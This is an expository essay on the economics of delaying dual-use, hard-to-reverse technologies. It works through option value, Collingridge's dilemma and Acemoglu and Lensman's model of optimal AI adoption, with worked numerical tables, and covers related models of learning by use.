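# Whether to Delay Dual-Use Technologies That Are Hard to Reverse

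## Dual use, irreversibility and the cost of delay

A dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. For example, biologists alter viruses to study disease and make vaccines, but the same methods could let a terrorist group design a virus far deadlier than any in nature. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, imagines a philanthropist who pays for reforms that speed up science. People become healthier and richer, but the discovery that makes such weapons possible also comes sooner, and the damage could outweigh the benefits.

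One response is to delay the technology. This gives up some of its benefit in exchange for time, which is most useful when a mistake would be hard to undo.

### Where a delay can act

A delay can hold back a technology's development, its release to others, or its adoption. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos, which slowed the development of stem-cell science, though private and state money kept the field going. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1952 delays the release of existing inventions by letting US officials keep a patent secret if they judge that publishing it would harm national security. The European Union's limits on genetically modified crops hold back adoption. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviews these and many other restrictions and finds that bans restrain research and commercial use more easily than they restrain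 the technologies themselves. Unlike criminals, researchers mostly work in the open, inside organisations that try to obey the law and that depend on funding and prestige.

A developer can also hurry at one point and pause at another. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) finds that under many assumptions the best course for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract, which is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

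### Irreversibility and option value

Irreversibility is the chance that people cannot withdraw a technology, or undo its harm, once it is in use. It comes in degrees. The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* separates effects that fade when people stop sustaining them from effects that last unless people work to reverse them. Nobody can recall a published recipe the way a manufacturer can recall a faulty drug. Gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population such as mosquitoes, may be closer to the recipe. The Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies technology and society, notes great uncertainty about whether anyone could confine a gene drive to one region.

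*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and separate work by the economist Claude Henry the same year brought irreversibility into cost-benefit analysis. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains their idea with a forest that a government can preserve or clear for farming. The government knows what the crops will be worth but not what the forest is worth, since nobody has fully studied its species. Clearing the forest now rules out preserving it later, while preserving it now leaves both choices open next year, when the government may know more. An analyst who compares clearing now only with preserving forever undervalues the standing forest, because that comparison leaves out the option of preserving now and deciding later.

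The same reasoning applies to a new technology, with adoption in the place of clearing. Suppose that a technology is worth +10 to society with probability 80% and −30 with probability 20%, and that nobody can withdraw it. Adopting it now is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

An ordinary cost-benefit test would approve it. But suppose that waiting a year forfeits 2 of the benefit and reveals which case holds. If the technology is good, society adopts it and gains 8. If it is harmful, society turns it down and loses nothing. Waiting is then worth

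0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4.

The difference of 4.4 is the option value, the value of keeping the choice open until more is known. Environmental economists call it quasi-option value. Financial economists use a closely related concept, real option value, for investments that a firm cannot recover. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) compares the two.

A little algebra shows what drives the result. Write *p* for the probability that the technology is good, *h* for the harm if it is not, and *c* for the benefit that waiting forfeits. Waiting beats adopting now whenever

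(1 − *p*) × *h* > *p* × *c*.

The left side is the expected harm that waiting avoids, and the right side is the expected benefit that it gives up. The gain of 10 does not appear because society collects it either way, less the cost of the wait. The size of the gain matters only if a more valuable technology raises the cost of each year of waiting. With the numbers above, waiting is better as long as it costs less than 7.5. If the answer took three years, at a cost of 2 a year, waiting would still be worth 3.2. If it took four, waiting would be worth 1.6, and society would do better to adopt at once.

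Two assumptions carry most of the weight: nobody can withdraw the technology, and waiting settles the question. The table relaxes each in turn.

| Choice | If good (80%) | If harmful (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, no withdrawal possible | +10 | −30 | 2.0 |
| Wait a year and learn which case holds | +8 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Adopt now, withdraw if harmful at a total loss of 5 | +10 | −5 | 7.0 |
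| Wait a year, learn nothing, then adopt | +8 | −30 | 0.4 |

If society can notice the harm and withdraw the technology at a total loss of 5, adopting now is the better choice. Waiting is better only when that loss exceeds 8. If society learns nothing during the year, it faces the same gamble as before with less to gain. The OECD chapter also argues that delay has no benefit when nothing can resolve the ignorance.

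Most real cases lie in between. Suppose a year of study flags a harmful technology with probability *q* and never flags a good one. Waiting is then worth 0.4 + 6*q*, which exceeds 2 once *q* is above about 27%. Even a poor test is enough here, because the harm is so large compared with the loss from a year's delay. No test can help, however, when the information comes only from use. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the case for waiting can disappear when only an irreversible commitment yields new information, and illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms.

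It is less clear how much option value matters in practice. In a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, reported in the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than conventional questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. The 1974 result also concerns all-or-nothing choices, and it holds much less widely when a decision-maker can choose how much to invest. For a technology that society can adopt gradually, the example above shows which factors matter but does not establish a general rule.

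Irreversibility does not always favour waiting. A government cannot recover the money it spends on cutting emissions, but the warming that results from spending nothing is also irreversible. Regulations can be hard to reverse too. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* observes that regulators rarely repeal them, so a ban meant to last until the evidence is in may remain in place afterwards.

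The precautionary principle applies similar reasoning in law. It began in West German environmental law in the 1970s, and some European Union legislation is now based on it. Definitions vary, but under a widely used one from the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective protection where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) connect the principle to the economics of learning, as a guide for managing a risk while information about the damage is still coming in. Critics usually object that it sacrifices benefits. The Rathenau Instituut, which supports the principle, accepts that invoking it too readily can leave a technology's opportunities unused. The Rio wording does not specify how long a government should wait or how much benefit it should give up for safety.

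### Collingridge's dilemma

The worked case assumes that society can learn about a harm while it can still act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that this is often untrue, because a technology is easiest to control when people know least about it. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his argument that avoiding a harm requires both knowing that the technology will cause it and being able to change the technology. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed the design of the car, but nobody could foresee lead in petrol or air pollution on the scale that followed. Today everyone can see the effects, but change is hard because so many other technologies now depend on the car. Collingridge wrote that by the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly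 and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

Using a technology reveals its effects but also makes it harder to withdraw, so a society that adopts one in order to learn about it may no longer be able to act on what it learns. A society that waits keeps control but may learn little. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct and keeping several technical options open. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can judge how much flexibility to pay for without the forecasts that Collingridge thought impossible. A less flexible course may be just as reasonable when a problem is pressing, and Croy gives the search for a cure for AIDS as an example.

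The dilemma is also less absolute than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on the record of environmental and safety regulation, points out that many new technologies do harm by familiar means. Regulators who know how combustion pollutes the air can foresee much of the pollution from a new engine. Civil aviation is harder to analyse, but its operators are few and competent enough to build in several layers of protection. In most of the successes the article describes, regulation lagged behind the technology and then caught up. But the article counts this pattern as success only if the natural environment does not suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime. The record is therefore least reassuring about technologies that are hard to reverse.

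### Von Neumann's doubt about separation

Much of the problem would go away if people could hold back the harmful uses of a technology and keep the useful ones. The mathematician John von Neumann, then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) that they could not. He thought the parts of science and technology were so intertwined that, in the long run, only an end to all technological progress would stop the dangerous parts. In the short run, useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone "to separate the lions from the lambs". As evidence, he cited officials' efforts to separate classified military science from open science, which succeeded for perhaps half a decade.

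Von Neumann argued that because harmful techniques have military uses and are so closely related to useful ones, any country that breaks a ban gains an advantage over those that keep it. A ban would therefore need worldwide enforcement, but he thought an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only in a world that had already settled its international conflicts.

This is a strong argument against permanent prohibition but a weaker one against delay. Von Neumann granted that a separation might last some years, and that even a few years' gain may be important in military matters. Clancy builds on that concession, arguing that if AI may soon transform society, several years of differential technological development (changing the order in which technologies arrive) could be quite valuable. Some bans have also lasted longer than von Neumann estimated. His 1955 essay predicted forms of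 climatic warfare "as yet unimagined". A 1977 convention banned the hostile modification of weather and climate, and Sandberg reports that militarily useful weather control still does not exist. The ban may be only part of the reason, since cloud seeding over Vietnam had already proved unreliable and armies had little to give up.

### What delay costs

The 2 that society loses by waiting a year stands for several kinds of loss. The most obvious is that, during the delay, people go without the income, convenience and better health that the technology would have brought. These benefits can be large. In Clancy's preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, before accounting for new dangers.

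Later progress cannot make up for deaths that a delay failed to prevent. A medicine that arrives ten years late still helps the people who are alive to take it, but not those who died waiting, so the harm from delay can also be irreversible. Bostrom builds the case for speed on this point, comparing the development of superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The comparison depends on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. On an impersonal view, which also counts all possible future people, human extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of today's patients, and the same risk would be much harder to accept.

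Delay also leaves other dangers in place. A country that slows biology for fear of engineered pandemics will face the next natural pandemic with older vaccines. In the worked case, declining the technology has a value of exactly zero, as if the world without it were safe. If that world carries risks that the technology would reduce, each year of waiting forgoes more benefit, and the option value shrinks.

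### Two meanings of "fast"

Some people hold that the faster a transformation will be, the stronger the case for delay. "Fast" can refer to a growth rate (how quickly a technology's capabilities improve each year) or an arrival date (how soon the transformation comes). A technology might arrive next year and then improve slowly, or arrive in 2060 and improve tenfold in a year.

Faster growth can strengthen the case for waiting while society learns, because a year's wait gives up only what the still-immature technology can do this year, while an irreversible harm may grow along with the technology's capabilities. In the worked case, if the eventual gain and harm double while the loss from waiting stays at 2, the advantage of waiting rises from 4.4 to 10.4. Doubling every number, including that loss, would not change the decision. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman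 (2024) use a full economic model to show that a higher growth rate makes slower adoption optimal, provided that the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

The arrival-date argument concerns how long a delay must last. Clancy raises the possibility that advanced AI will bring defences against engineered viruses. If it does so within a few years, briefly delaying dangerous biology could keep the weapons from arriving before the defences. If the defences are fifty years away, the same policy would slow medicine for fifty years. The policy delays biology while waiting for AI, and the argument for it does not depend on how steeply AI improves once it arrives. A forecast of early AI therefore does not support the growth-rate argument, and a model in which rapid growth slows adoption is not a reason to pause biology.

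## Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

The growth-rate argument rests largely on one economic model, which MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman circulated in 2023 and revised and published in 2024. They had generative AI in mind, but the model applies to any technology that can spread through the whole economy, speeds up growth and may have harmful uses. They ask how quickly society should adopt such a technology while it is still learning whether the harm is real. They find that faster growth can justify slower adoption, which is surprising because one would expect society to adopt a better technology sooner.

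### Sectors, disaster and belief

In the model, each of the economy's many sectors uses either an old technology or a new one. A sector produces *Q*ₒ a year with the old technology and *αQ*ₙ with the new one, where *Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ are the technologies' qualities and *α* measures how well the new technology suits the work. The qualities grow at yearly rates *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ, and *g*ₙ is higher.

The new technology may also lead to a disaster, in which it proves to have many harmful uses. Nobody knows in advance whether the disaster will come, but if it will, it has a fixed chance *λ* of arriving in any given year. From then on, every sector that uses the new technology suffers damage of *δQ*ₙ a year, where *δ* varies by sector. The damage is proportional to quality because it comes from misuse of the same capabilities that make the technology productive. For example, improving an AI system's writing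 also improves the disinformation it can produce.

Sectors that still use the old technology are unharmed. Those that use the new one try to switch back, but each has a probability *η* of being unable to, in which case it stays with the new technology forever. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

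As years go by without a disaster, society grows more confident that none is coming. By Bayes' rule, the probability *μ* that the technology is of the disastrous kind falls at the rate *λμ*(1 − *μ*). If *μ* starts at 20% and *λ* is 5% a year, *μ* drops to 8.4% after twenty years without a disaster and 5.3% after thirty. In the model, *μ* falls at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does.

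### The adoption rule

Acemoglu and Lensman first work out what a planner acting for the whole of society would do. The planner wants the highest expected total of output minus damages, and discounts the future at a yearly rate *ρ*. They begin with large damages, meaning that *δ* is at least as big as *α*, so that after a disaster the harm in each sector cancels everything the new technology produces there. Before any disaster, the planner should use the new technology in a sector whenever

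*αQ*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [ *Q*ₒ / (*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − *α*)*Q*ₙ / (*ρ* − *g*ₙ) ].

The left side is the extra output the sector gains this year from the new technology. On the right, *μλη* is the chance that the disaster strikes this year and leaves the sector unable to switch back. The brackets contain the loss if that happens, which is the output the sector would have produced with the old technology plus the new technology's damage net of its remaining output. Both are streams that continue forever. A stream that starts at *Q* and grows at rate *g* is worth *Q* / (*ρ* − *g*) today, so the growth rates appear in the denominators.

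If *α* and *η* are the same everywhere, sectors differ only in their damages, and the planner adopts the technology in every sector where *δ* is below some threshold *L*. Solving the rule for that threshold gives

(*L* − *α*) / (*ρ* − *g*ₙ) = (*α* − e^(−*q*)) / (*μλη*) − e^(−*q*) / (*ρ* − *g*ₒ).

This is equation 7 in Acemoglu and Lensman's working paper and equation 8 in the published version. The quality gap *q* is the logarithm of *Q*ₙ/*Q*ₒ, so e^(−*q*) is the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's. As the gap widens and *μ* falls, the threshold rises and riskier sectors adopt the new technology.

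### Why a faster technology can be worth waiting for

The paper's numerical example sets the discount rate *ρ* at 4% and assumes that the old technology improves at 2% a year, roughly the trend growth of rich economies. A disaster, if one is coming, takes twenty years to arrive on average (*λ* = 0.05), and half of the sectors using the new technology would then be stuck with it (*η* = 0.5). The starting probability of a disaster is 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the example also covers lesser misuses. Damages are spread evenly across sectors, from one to five times gross output, and *α* is 1. The two technologies start out equally good, and the new one then improves at either 2.6% or 3.8% a year. Both figures come from a McKinsey forecast that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to US growth.

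The table applies the adoption rule to a sector whose damages are twice its gross output thirty years in. The old technology's output that year is set to 1.

| | New technology improves at 2.6% | New technology improves at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output this year | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Chance this year of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Loss if that happens | 136 | 908 |
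| Expected loss | 0.18 | 1.20 |
| Better choice | Adopt | Wait |

The sector should adopt the slower technology in about year 29 but wait until year 37 to adopt the faster one. The first reason is that damages grow along with the technology, so a sector stuck with a fast-improving technology faces growing harm. The faster technology offers more than three times the gain of the slower one, but its expected loss is almost seven times as large.

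The second reason is that faster growth makes a short delay matter less. When a technology improves at almost the rate at which society discounts the future, the output of distant years counts for nearly as much as this year's, so a single year is a small part of the total. In the example, a year without the technology forgoes about 1.4% of the discounted value of everything it will ever produce if it improves at 2.6%, and about 0.2% if it improves at 3.8%. As *g*ₙ approaches *ρ*, the total grows without limit. The loss from a short delay becomes trivial by comparison, while the loss from being stuck after a disaster becomes enormous. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that optimal adoption then falls to zero.

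### How adoption unfolds

Faster growth also favors faster adoption, because it widens the quality gap and so raises the gain from adopting. Early on, this effect can outweigh the concern about being stuck with the technology. The next table gives the share of sectors that should be using the new technology, computed from equation 7 with the paper's parameters.

| Year | Probability of a disaster (*μ*) | Optimal adoption, 2.6% growth | Optimal adoption, 3.8% growth |
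|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

At year 20, the faster technology is slightly ahead in adoption. The order reverses just before year 22, and by year 30 the slower technology has twice the adoption. Such a reversal must eventually come, according to Proposition 2 in the paper. For any growth rate, there is a date after which a slightly higher rate would mean less adoption, and that date comes sooner for technologies that improve faster. Acemoglu and Lensman report full adoption after about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one.

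Adoption in both cases starts slowly and then speeds up, although society learns less each year. The planner tolerates a certain expected damage, the product of *μ* and *δ*. When *μ* falls from 10% to 5%, the tolerable *δ* roughly doubles, and another halving doubles it again, so each gain in confidence allows adoption in more sectors than the last. This pattern depends on sectors differing in their damages. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) finds that if sectors differ in their benefits instead, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

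### A result that needs growth close to the discount rate

The two growth rates in the paper make the result look more general than it is. Equation 7 gives the following shares for year 30 when only the growth rate varies. The last column repeats the calculation with a discount rate of 5%.

| Growth rate of the new technology | Adoption at year 30, discount rate 4% | Adoption at year 30, discount rate 5% |
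|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 0% | 9% |
| 2.6% | 29% | 58% |
| 3.0% | 40% | 86% |
| 3.4% | 34% | 95% |
| 3.8% | 14% | 89% |

With the paper's discount rate, optimal adoption rises with the technology's growth rate up to about 3%, then falls, so raising growth from 2.6% to 3.0% speeds up adoption. A technology that barely improves on the old one is not worth the risk, while one that improves at nearly the discount rate is too dangerous to adopt if it can't easily be abandoned. Proposition 2 still holds, but its critical date for a technology improving at 2.6% is about 250 years away, long after every sector has adopted.

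Raising the discount rate from 4% to 5% reverses the paper's comparison. At 5%, the faster technology reaches full adoption after about 32 years and the slower one after 36. There is no strong reason to prefer 4%. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 5% and treats rates from 3% to 7% as plausible.

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth suggest where the economy might fall in the table. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected US growth of 2.5% a year. The economists forecast 3.5% in a scenario of rapid progress, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. With these figures for *g*ₙ and a discount rate of 4%, optimal adoption at year 30 is 23% in the ordinary forecast and 30%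 in the rapid scenario, so on these numbers faster progress is a reason to adopt slightly sooner.

The experts as a whole forecast growth of about 4% in the rapid scenario, which equals the paper's discount rate. The model cannot handle this case because it requires *g*ₙ to stay below *ρ*. Otherwise the discounted value of future output is infinite and the planner cannot compare policies. The top of the McKinsey range, which would put growth at 5.6%, also violates this condition. The people most worried about a fast transformation often expect much faster growth than that, so the model is least useful for the scenarios that concern them most. At the other extreme, Karger and colleagues cite Acemoglu's own estimate that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. If that were the new technology's entire advantage, under equation 7 no sector would adopt it for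 about 45 years, because there would be so little to gain.

### How long a sector stays stuck

It matters so much how close the growth rate is to the discount rate because the model assumes that a stuck sector never escapes. With a 4% discount rate and 3.8% growth, half of the discounted damage falls more than 340 years after the disaster. At 2.6% growth, half falls after about 50 years. The case for delaying the faster technology therefore depends heavily on harms to people centuries from now, who in the model still have no way to repair or replace the technology.

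Suppose instead that a stuck sector can return to the old technology fifty years after the disaster. With the adoption rule changed to allow this, the sector with damages of twice its output should adopt the slower technology in about year 22 and the faster one in about year 13. Faster growth now brings adoption forward instead of delaying it, although fifty years with a harmful technology would still be a serious reason for caution.

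Optimal adoption also depends on how likely a sector is to get stuck with the technology. If one sector in ten could not switch back, rather than one in two, optimal adoption at year 20 would rise from 3% to 78% for the slower technology and from 5% to 34% for the faster one. The faster technology spreads less in the one-in-ten case because the few sectors that get stuck remain so forever. A government that can keep a technology reversible, for example by making schools or hospitals maintain an alternative, may gain more from doing so than from a long delay.

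### Damages that stay small or stop growing

In the abstract of their 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman required only that damages be proportional to the technology's productivity gains. In the published 2024 version, they added that damages must also be large, and moved the case of small damages from an appendix into the main text as Proposition 4. They also corrected the condition under which adoption speeds up over time, which they had stated the wrong way round in the working paper.

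When damages in a sector are smaller than what the new technology produces there, the sector still has a net gain after a disaster, and that gain grows as the technology improves. Faster growth then speeds up adoption. Some delay can still be worthwhile, since a sector might do better with the old technology for a few years after a disaster, until the new one has improved enough to make up for the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman add that if the size of the damages is unknown, any chance of large ones lengthens the optimal delay, even if the expected damage is small.

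The assumption that damages grow in proportion to quality matters just as much. The appendix instead fixes damages at their initial level, between one and five times initial output. Faster growth then always favours faster adoption, because the technology's output eventually outgrows the harm. Under this version of the rule, about 11% of sectors should be using the slower technology at year 10, and about 95% the faster one. With proportional damages, almost no sector should be using either by then.

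Which assumption is better depends on the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that most of the dangers people fear from generative AI grow with its capabilities. That is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation, but less so for their own example of schools. A pupil who lets a chatbot do the homework can lose an education, but a chatbot twice as good would not double that loss. Extinction does not fit either, because the model describes damage that people suffer every year and subtracts it from their output one for one. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge in a footnote that this may not hold for existential risks.

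The reason for slow adoption matters as well as the size of the harm. In *Too fast to adjust* (2026), a gradual rollout helps because it gives the economy time to absorb the displacement AI causes. The harm from displacement does not grow with the technology's capabilities as Acemoglu and Lensman's damages do. If the gain from the technology is large enough, immediate adoption is at least as good as any slower pace.

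### Why firms adopt too early

In a market, firms rather than the planner decide when to adopt, and each firm considers only the damage it will suffer, which is usually less than the damage to society. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is a social media platform that profits from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. Such a firm follows the same rule as the planner but with a smaller *δ*, so it adopts sooner.

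The paper illustrates the gap by setting each firm's private damage to the square root of the social damage. A firm whose technology would cost society four times its output, for example, would itself lose twice its output. Equation 7 then gives these shares for year 30:

| Growth rate of the new technology | Optimal adoption | Adoption by firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 29% | 92% |
| 3.8% | 14% | 37% |

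Firms also adopt more slowly when growth is faster, but from a much higher level of adoption. They reach full adoption after about 31 years instead of 43 when growth is slower, and after 40 instead of 59 when growth is faster.

Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. A social planner would start with the sectors where the technology does the least damage to society, but in a market the first to adopt are those that would bear the least damage themselves. If disinformation is very harmful to society but almost harmless to the platforms, the platforms will be among the first adopters when they should be among the last. The technology could then be in the wrong sectors even if the overall level of adoption were right.

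### What taxes and sandboxes can correct

The simplest remedy is a tax on using the new technology before any disaster, set separately for each sector. If *γ* is the private damage, the right tax is

*μλη* × (*δ* − *γ*)*Q*ₙ / (*ρ* − *g*ₙ),

which is the expected damage that the firm would otherwise ignore. Each firm then faces the full social cost and adopts when the planner would want it to. The tax can be very large. For a sector with social damage of four times its output and private damage of twice its output, it comes to about 19% of gross output at year 30 in the slower case and 132% in the faster case. A tax above 100% works like a ban. It eventually falls to zero, provided that society learns about the danger faster than the technology improves.

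Such a tax requires the government to know the likely damage in every sector. A single tax rate for all sectors would require much less information, but it cannot change the order in which they adopt. Sectors where firms face low private damages still adopt first, so the tax can achieve the best outcome only if those sectors also have low social damages. In the worst case, ranking sectors by private damages gives the exact reverse of ranking them by social damages. The appendix shows that the best single tax then delays adoption in every sector until a certain date, when they all adopt at once.

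A regulatory sandbox, as Acemoglu and Lensman use the term, can change the order in which sectors adopt a technology. The government lets sectors with social damages below some limit use the technology freely and bars the rest until a set date, whereas the term usually refers to a supervised trial. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some sandbox of this kind is always better than no regulation, because the first firm to adopt in a high-damage sector does so too early, and a rule that holds it back briefly must help.

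A sandbox still gets the timing of adoption wrong. Firms inside it adopt too early because nothing makes them count the harm they do to others. Those outside it all wait for the same date, although some could safely start earlier and others should wait longer. Combining the sandbox with a tax works better than either alone. The government must also be able to rank sectors by social damage, though less precisely than sector-by-sector taxes would require. As evidence that regulators can do this, the authors cite the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for uses it classes as high-risk. They add that such rules should change as AI becomes more capable and its dangers become clearer.

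### Risk neutrality

The planner is risk neutral and so, unlike most people, values an extra dollar equally in a rich society and a poor one. The *GATE* model uses a relative risk aversion of about 1.5, based on a large set of studies, where zero would be neutral. Acemoglu and Lensman leave risk aversion to future work, and it is not obvious whether including it would favor faster or slower adoption.

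A risk-averse planner would fear disaster more, which favours delay. The planner would also value extra output less as society grew richer. If risk aversion is above 1, faster growth therefore makes the distant future count for less, so it would no longer bring the planner close to the point where a year's delay sacrifices almost nothing. The economist Charles Jones has shown that the degree of risk aversion greatly affects whether a dangerous technology's benefits justify its risks.

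### Adoption and development

The result applies only to slower adoption. The model assumes that the new technology improves at the same rate whether every sector uses it or none does, so a society that waits thirty years can then adopt a technology that has improved for thirty years. In practice, developers pay for much of their research from sales and learn from how people use their products. If slower adoption also slowed improvement, a society would lose more by waiting than the model implies.

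Many current proposals would slow development instead. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, classes Acemoglu and Lensman's work as a study of adoption, and examines plans that would hold back the capabilities of the most advanced AI systems. The distinction affects how much is lost in a short delay. In the faster case, leaving the technology unused for a year forgoes about 0.2% of the discounted value of its output. If the technology instead stops improving for a year and never catches up, it is about 3.7% less productive in every later year, so the loss is nearly twenty times as large. A pause in development might still be worthwhile, since it would also hold back the damages, but it can't be justified on the grounds that waiting sacrifices almost nothing.

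The model also has a single planner and no other countries. In a post on the working paper, the economics blog Marginal Revolution listed rival nations with weaker safety procedures as a reason to move faster. It also warned that regulation could make the technology more dangerous, for instance by driving development into open-source projects that are harder to monitor. The model leaves out both effects, either of which could outweigh the gain from waiting.

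### Learning without use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns equally fast whether or not it uses the technology. They defend this by saying that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They accept that early adoption might also teach society about the dangers, and that trying the technology in a few sectors could then make sense. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, similarly concludes that uncertainty raises the value of delaying an irreversible deployment but can also raise the value of a small pilot whose losses are limited.

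*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) describes the model as one in which the planner learns only by waiting. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) attributes the model's case for delay to that assumption. If a harm appears only once people use the technology, *μ* does not fall during a delay, and in year 30 the planner still believes that the chance of a disaster is 20%.

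## What waiting teaches and what only use can teach

Gans (*Economic Policy*, 2025) works out what to do when society learns nothing by waiting. A planner chooses how widely people adopt AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* per period, but if the technology is harmful, it also causes damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner initially believes the technology is harmful with probability *μ*. If it is, the chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of society that has adopted it, so adoption by a tenth of society gives a 10% chance of discovery, full adoption makes discovery certain, and no adoption makes it impossible.

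Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", his name for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that a laboratory has a fixed chance of finding the harm in each period.

### Adopting in order to learn

Suppose that *b* is 1 and *d* is 4, so that a good technology gains 1 per period and a harmful one loses 3, the same proportions as in the worked case of the first section. Leave out discounting, and suppose first that society can abandon the technology after one period. If *μ* is 20%, full adoption is worth 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 in the first period and reveals whether the technology is good. Society then keeps a good technology and drops a harmful one, so the second period is worth 0.8 on average and the total is 1.0. A planner who waits learns nothing in the first period and can expect only 0.2 in the second.

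Adoption can be worthwhile even when the planner expects to lose by it at first. If *μ* is 35%, the first period is worth −0.4, but what society learns makes the second worth 0.65. With *δ* as the weight on the second period, full adoption is better than none whenever

*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*).

In the example the limit is 40%. Without any learning, it would be 25%.

Now suppose that everyone who adopts in the first period must keep the technology. If a share *x* of society adopts and the planner extends the technology to everyone unless a harm appears, the expected value is

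(1 + *x*)(*b* − *μd*) + *μ* × *x*(1 − *x*) × (*d* − *b*).

The second term is the value of the information. It depends on *x*, the chance that the early adopters reveal the harm, and on 1 − *x*, the share of society that can still avoid it. Society learns nothing if nobody adopts, and learns the truth too late to act on it if everybody does. The best choice is in between, at 67% adoption when *μ* is 20%.

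The table compares the best level of first-period adoption under different ways of learning. The laboratory in the example detects half of all harmful technologies.

| Chance of harm | How society learns | Adoption if reversible | Adoption if irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | It cannot learn | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | Only from use | 100% | 67% |
| 20% | From a laboratory | 100% | 0% |
| 26% | It cannot learn | 0% | 0% |
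| 26% | Only from use | 100% | 47% |
| 26% | From a laboratory | 0% | 0% |

When adoption is irreversible and a laboratory can find the harm, the planner should wait. If only use can reveal the harm, a planner who thinks the technology is probably worth having should hold some of it back, while one who is slightly pessimistic should try it on part of society. Above about 29%, the pessimist should not adopt at all. (The January 2024 draft of Gans's paper contains two slips in its algebra, which would put this limit at 33% and the limit for reversible adoption at 67%.)

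Half of society is too large a share to be much of a trial. The share is so large because, in the model, learning is proportional to use. If the first few thousand users revealed most of what there was to know, the planner could learn nearly as much at far less risk.

### Harms that a laboratory can miss

Gans argues that laboratory tests work when the process under study behaves the same way outside the laboratory. This is broadly true of drugs, building materials and most physical products, which regulators already screen before sale. It is less true when the effect depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once millions use it. In schools, generative AI may make it harder to assess students and so weaken their motivation, but over time it may also give them new ways to learn. A test that detected only the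 harm to assessment and motivation could delay a technology that was beneficial overall.

The case for early use is therefore strongest for harms that emerge from widespread behaviour, appear soon and are small enough for society to survive. Gans has in mind job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and mostly sets catastrophic risks aside. Nobody should release an engineered virus to find out how deadly it is. The case is also weak for slow harms. In the model, full adoption reveals everything after one period, but the full effects of leaded petrol took decades to appear. During that time, wider use would have exposed more people to lead without teaching society much more about its effects.

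Society can also prepare for a harm before knowing whether it will come, for example by strengthening cybersecurity or support for people who lose their jobs. This makes early adoption safer but also reduces the need to learn quickly, because there is less harm to avoid. In the reversible example with *μ* at 20%, full adoption produces information worth 0.6, but only 0.2 if preparation halves the damage from 4 to 2.

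### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Society learns about most technologies both by using them and by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo combine learning by doing and learning by waiting in one model. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. The firm learns as the technology grows and as time passes, and the two sources of information may depend on each other. For example, a side effect may become visible only after many people have used a product for several years. The firm may know more than the regulator. It is also more willing than society to take risks, either because others bear part of the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains.

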